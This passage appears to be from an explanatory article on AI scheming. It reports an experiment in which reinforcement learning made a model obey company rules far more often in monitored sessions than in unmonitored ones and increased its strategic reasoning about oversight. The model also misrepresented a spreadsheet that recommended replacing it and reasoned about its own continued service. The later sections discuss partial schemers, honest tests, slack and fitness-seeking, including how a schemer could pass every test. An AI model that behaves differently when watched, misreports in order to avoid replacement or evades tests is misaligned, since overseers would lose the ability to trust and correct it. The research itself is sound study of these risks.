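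They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule went against the interests of some users. In one, a sales assistant had to recommend the paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. The model could find out whether a session was monitored. Every training session was monitored, so a model that always obeyed the rule would earn the same reward as one that obeyed only under monitoring. The table shows how much more often the model obeyed in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

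| Company rule | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan | 10 | 95 |
| Skip fixing code errors for users who do not pay | 1 | 61 |
| Send questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |

The model's written reasoning also changed. An AI classifier found strategic reasoning about oversight in between 2% and 26% of monitored sessions before reinforcement and in at least 92% afterward. In one of the earlier sessions, the model reasoned that future users would get no help if it were no longer in service. After the same reinforcement, a comparison model without the implanted traits developed no such pattern in two of the three settings. In the third, it developed a weaker pattern, which came from following the policy rather than from reasoning about oversight.

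The reward favoured obedience regardless of the model's reason for obeying. Most of this model's obedience already came from concern about oversight, so reinforcement strengthened that concern too. One of the gaps was so small at first that it might have been zero. It grew to 61 points on average, though it stayed near zero in one of the four runs. Reinforcement can therefore greatly strengthen a scheming tendency that a behavioural test would probably miss.

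The experiment provides much less evidence about where such a tendency would come from. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits that they expected to lead to scheming, and worded the tasks to bring out more of this kind of reasoning. The result replicated fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in a third model family. A gap between monitored and unmonitored sessions can also appear simply because a model's obedience has not yet generalized to unmonitored ones. The case for scheming therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, which the researchers have not yet checked against human judgements. In two of the settings, the gap began to shrink in some runs as training continued, and 20 steps of reinforcement were too few to show whether it would disappear.

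### Partial schemers

The same model schemed much less outside the kind of conflict it had trained on. Its scheming carried over among the three settings, but not to an independent test in which it had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that it misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of cases before reinforcement and generally less often afterwards. Even before reinforcement, it usually explained this by citing the disruption to its users, and rarely mentioned its own survival.

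Mallen and Shlegeris think people are too quick to assume that a schemer has the same long-term goal in every context. They cite Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, which schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others, but rarely schemed in general. They add that it might have cared about both values in both contexts.

A model can also have several motives at once. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who wants good performance reviews partly because she enjoys them and partly because she wants to keep her job. He thinks the important question is whether a model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous. It might be dangerous if it would support a takeover long after the episode, or deliberately do badly on work that would help people control AI.

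Developers can test this by credibly offering a model a reward for behaving badly, which Carlsmith calls an honest test. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode will accept and reveal its motives. A complete schemer may refuse, because it expects to gain more by continuing to look trustworthy. A partial schemer might sometimes accept and sometimes refuse.

If scheming comes in degrees, we have less reason to think training cannot produce it, but more reason to expect early schemers to make mistakes. Suppose a partial schemer reveals its scheming in 2% of tests. If the tests are independent, it has only a 13% chance of passing 100 of them. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that some schemers will mistake a test for a real opportunity to seize power, and that developers may then retrain them or stop using them. But a model that schemes only in situations nobody tests will pass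 every test.

Retraining could also make matters worse. Carlsmith warns that penalising a model for revealing its motives may teach it to be more careful about when it reveals them. In the cupcake example, training can make the agent take more coins by reducing its taste for cupcakes or by increasing the influence of its long-term goal, and its choices in training would look the same in both cases.

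Partial scheming may also be less stable than complete scheming. Hubinger expects a schemer's goals to "crystallize", or stop changing. Once it performs as well as it can for strategic reasons, it earns the same reward whether it ultimately wants coins or stamps, so training no longer pushes it toward either goal. A partial schemer's goals still affect its reward whenever it fails to act strategically, so training can still change them. Carlsmith doubts that even a complete schemer could keep its goals fixed, because further training would keep adjusting a network in which goals and skills are mixed together. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a schemer may never need to do anything in training except earn reward. Its other tendencies could then weaken from disuse, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

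### Tendencies that cost almost nothing

One reply is that training may not remove a weak tendency. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training lets behaviour fall short of the maximum reward. Training with little slack is like a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, while training with a lot of slack is more like a firm where people can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make money.

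Suppose a scheming tendency lowers the reward by 0.01 in one episode out of 10,000, which lowers the average reward by a millionth of a point. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, training would have to average about a trillion episodes to reduce the noise to that size. The tendency could easily survive, and a later stage of training might then strengthen it, as reinforcement did with Kimi K2.6.

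Carlsmith leans towards wanting less slack, because developers could then be more confident about what kind of model they would get. Less slack would help against tendencies that reduce reward. But if developers monitor every training session, a model that obeys only when monitored loses no reward, so less slack would not help against that behaviour. Developers would have to include sessions that the model believes are unmonitored and grade those too.

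A tendency does not grow just because training penalises it only slightly, and other motives may grow faster than scheming. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a group of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A model that seeks reward in the current episode needs no beyond-episode goal, which is the part of scheming that is hardest to explain. It is also faster, because it can skip reasoning about how reward serves some later purpose. Mallen and Shlegeris think this speed may favour fitness-seeking, while the large number of possible long-term goals favours scheming. They expect varied training to favour either of these over a collection of narrow habits, because general motives work better in unfamiliar tasks.

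If fitness-seeking develops first, it could remove the reward for becoming a schemer. A model that already gets as much reward as its abilities allow would gain none in training from a new long-term goal, and might lose a little if it used time on strategy. Such a goal could still arise as a side effect of something else, but gradient descent would not select for it directly.
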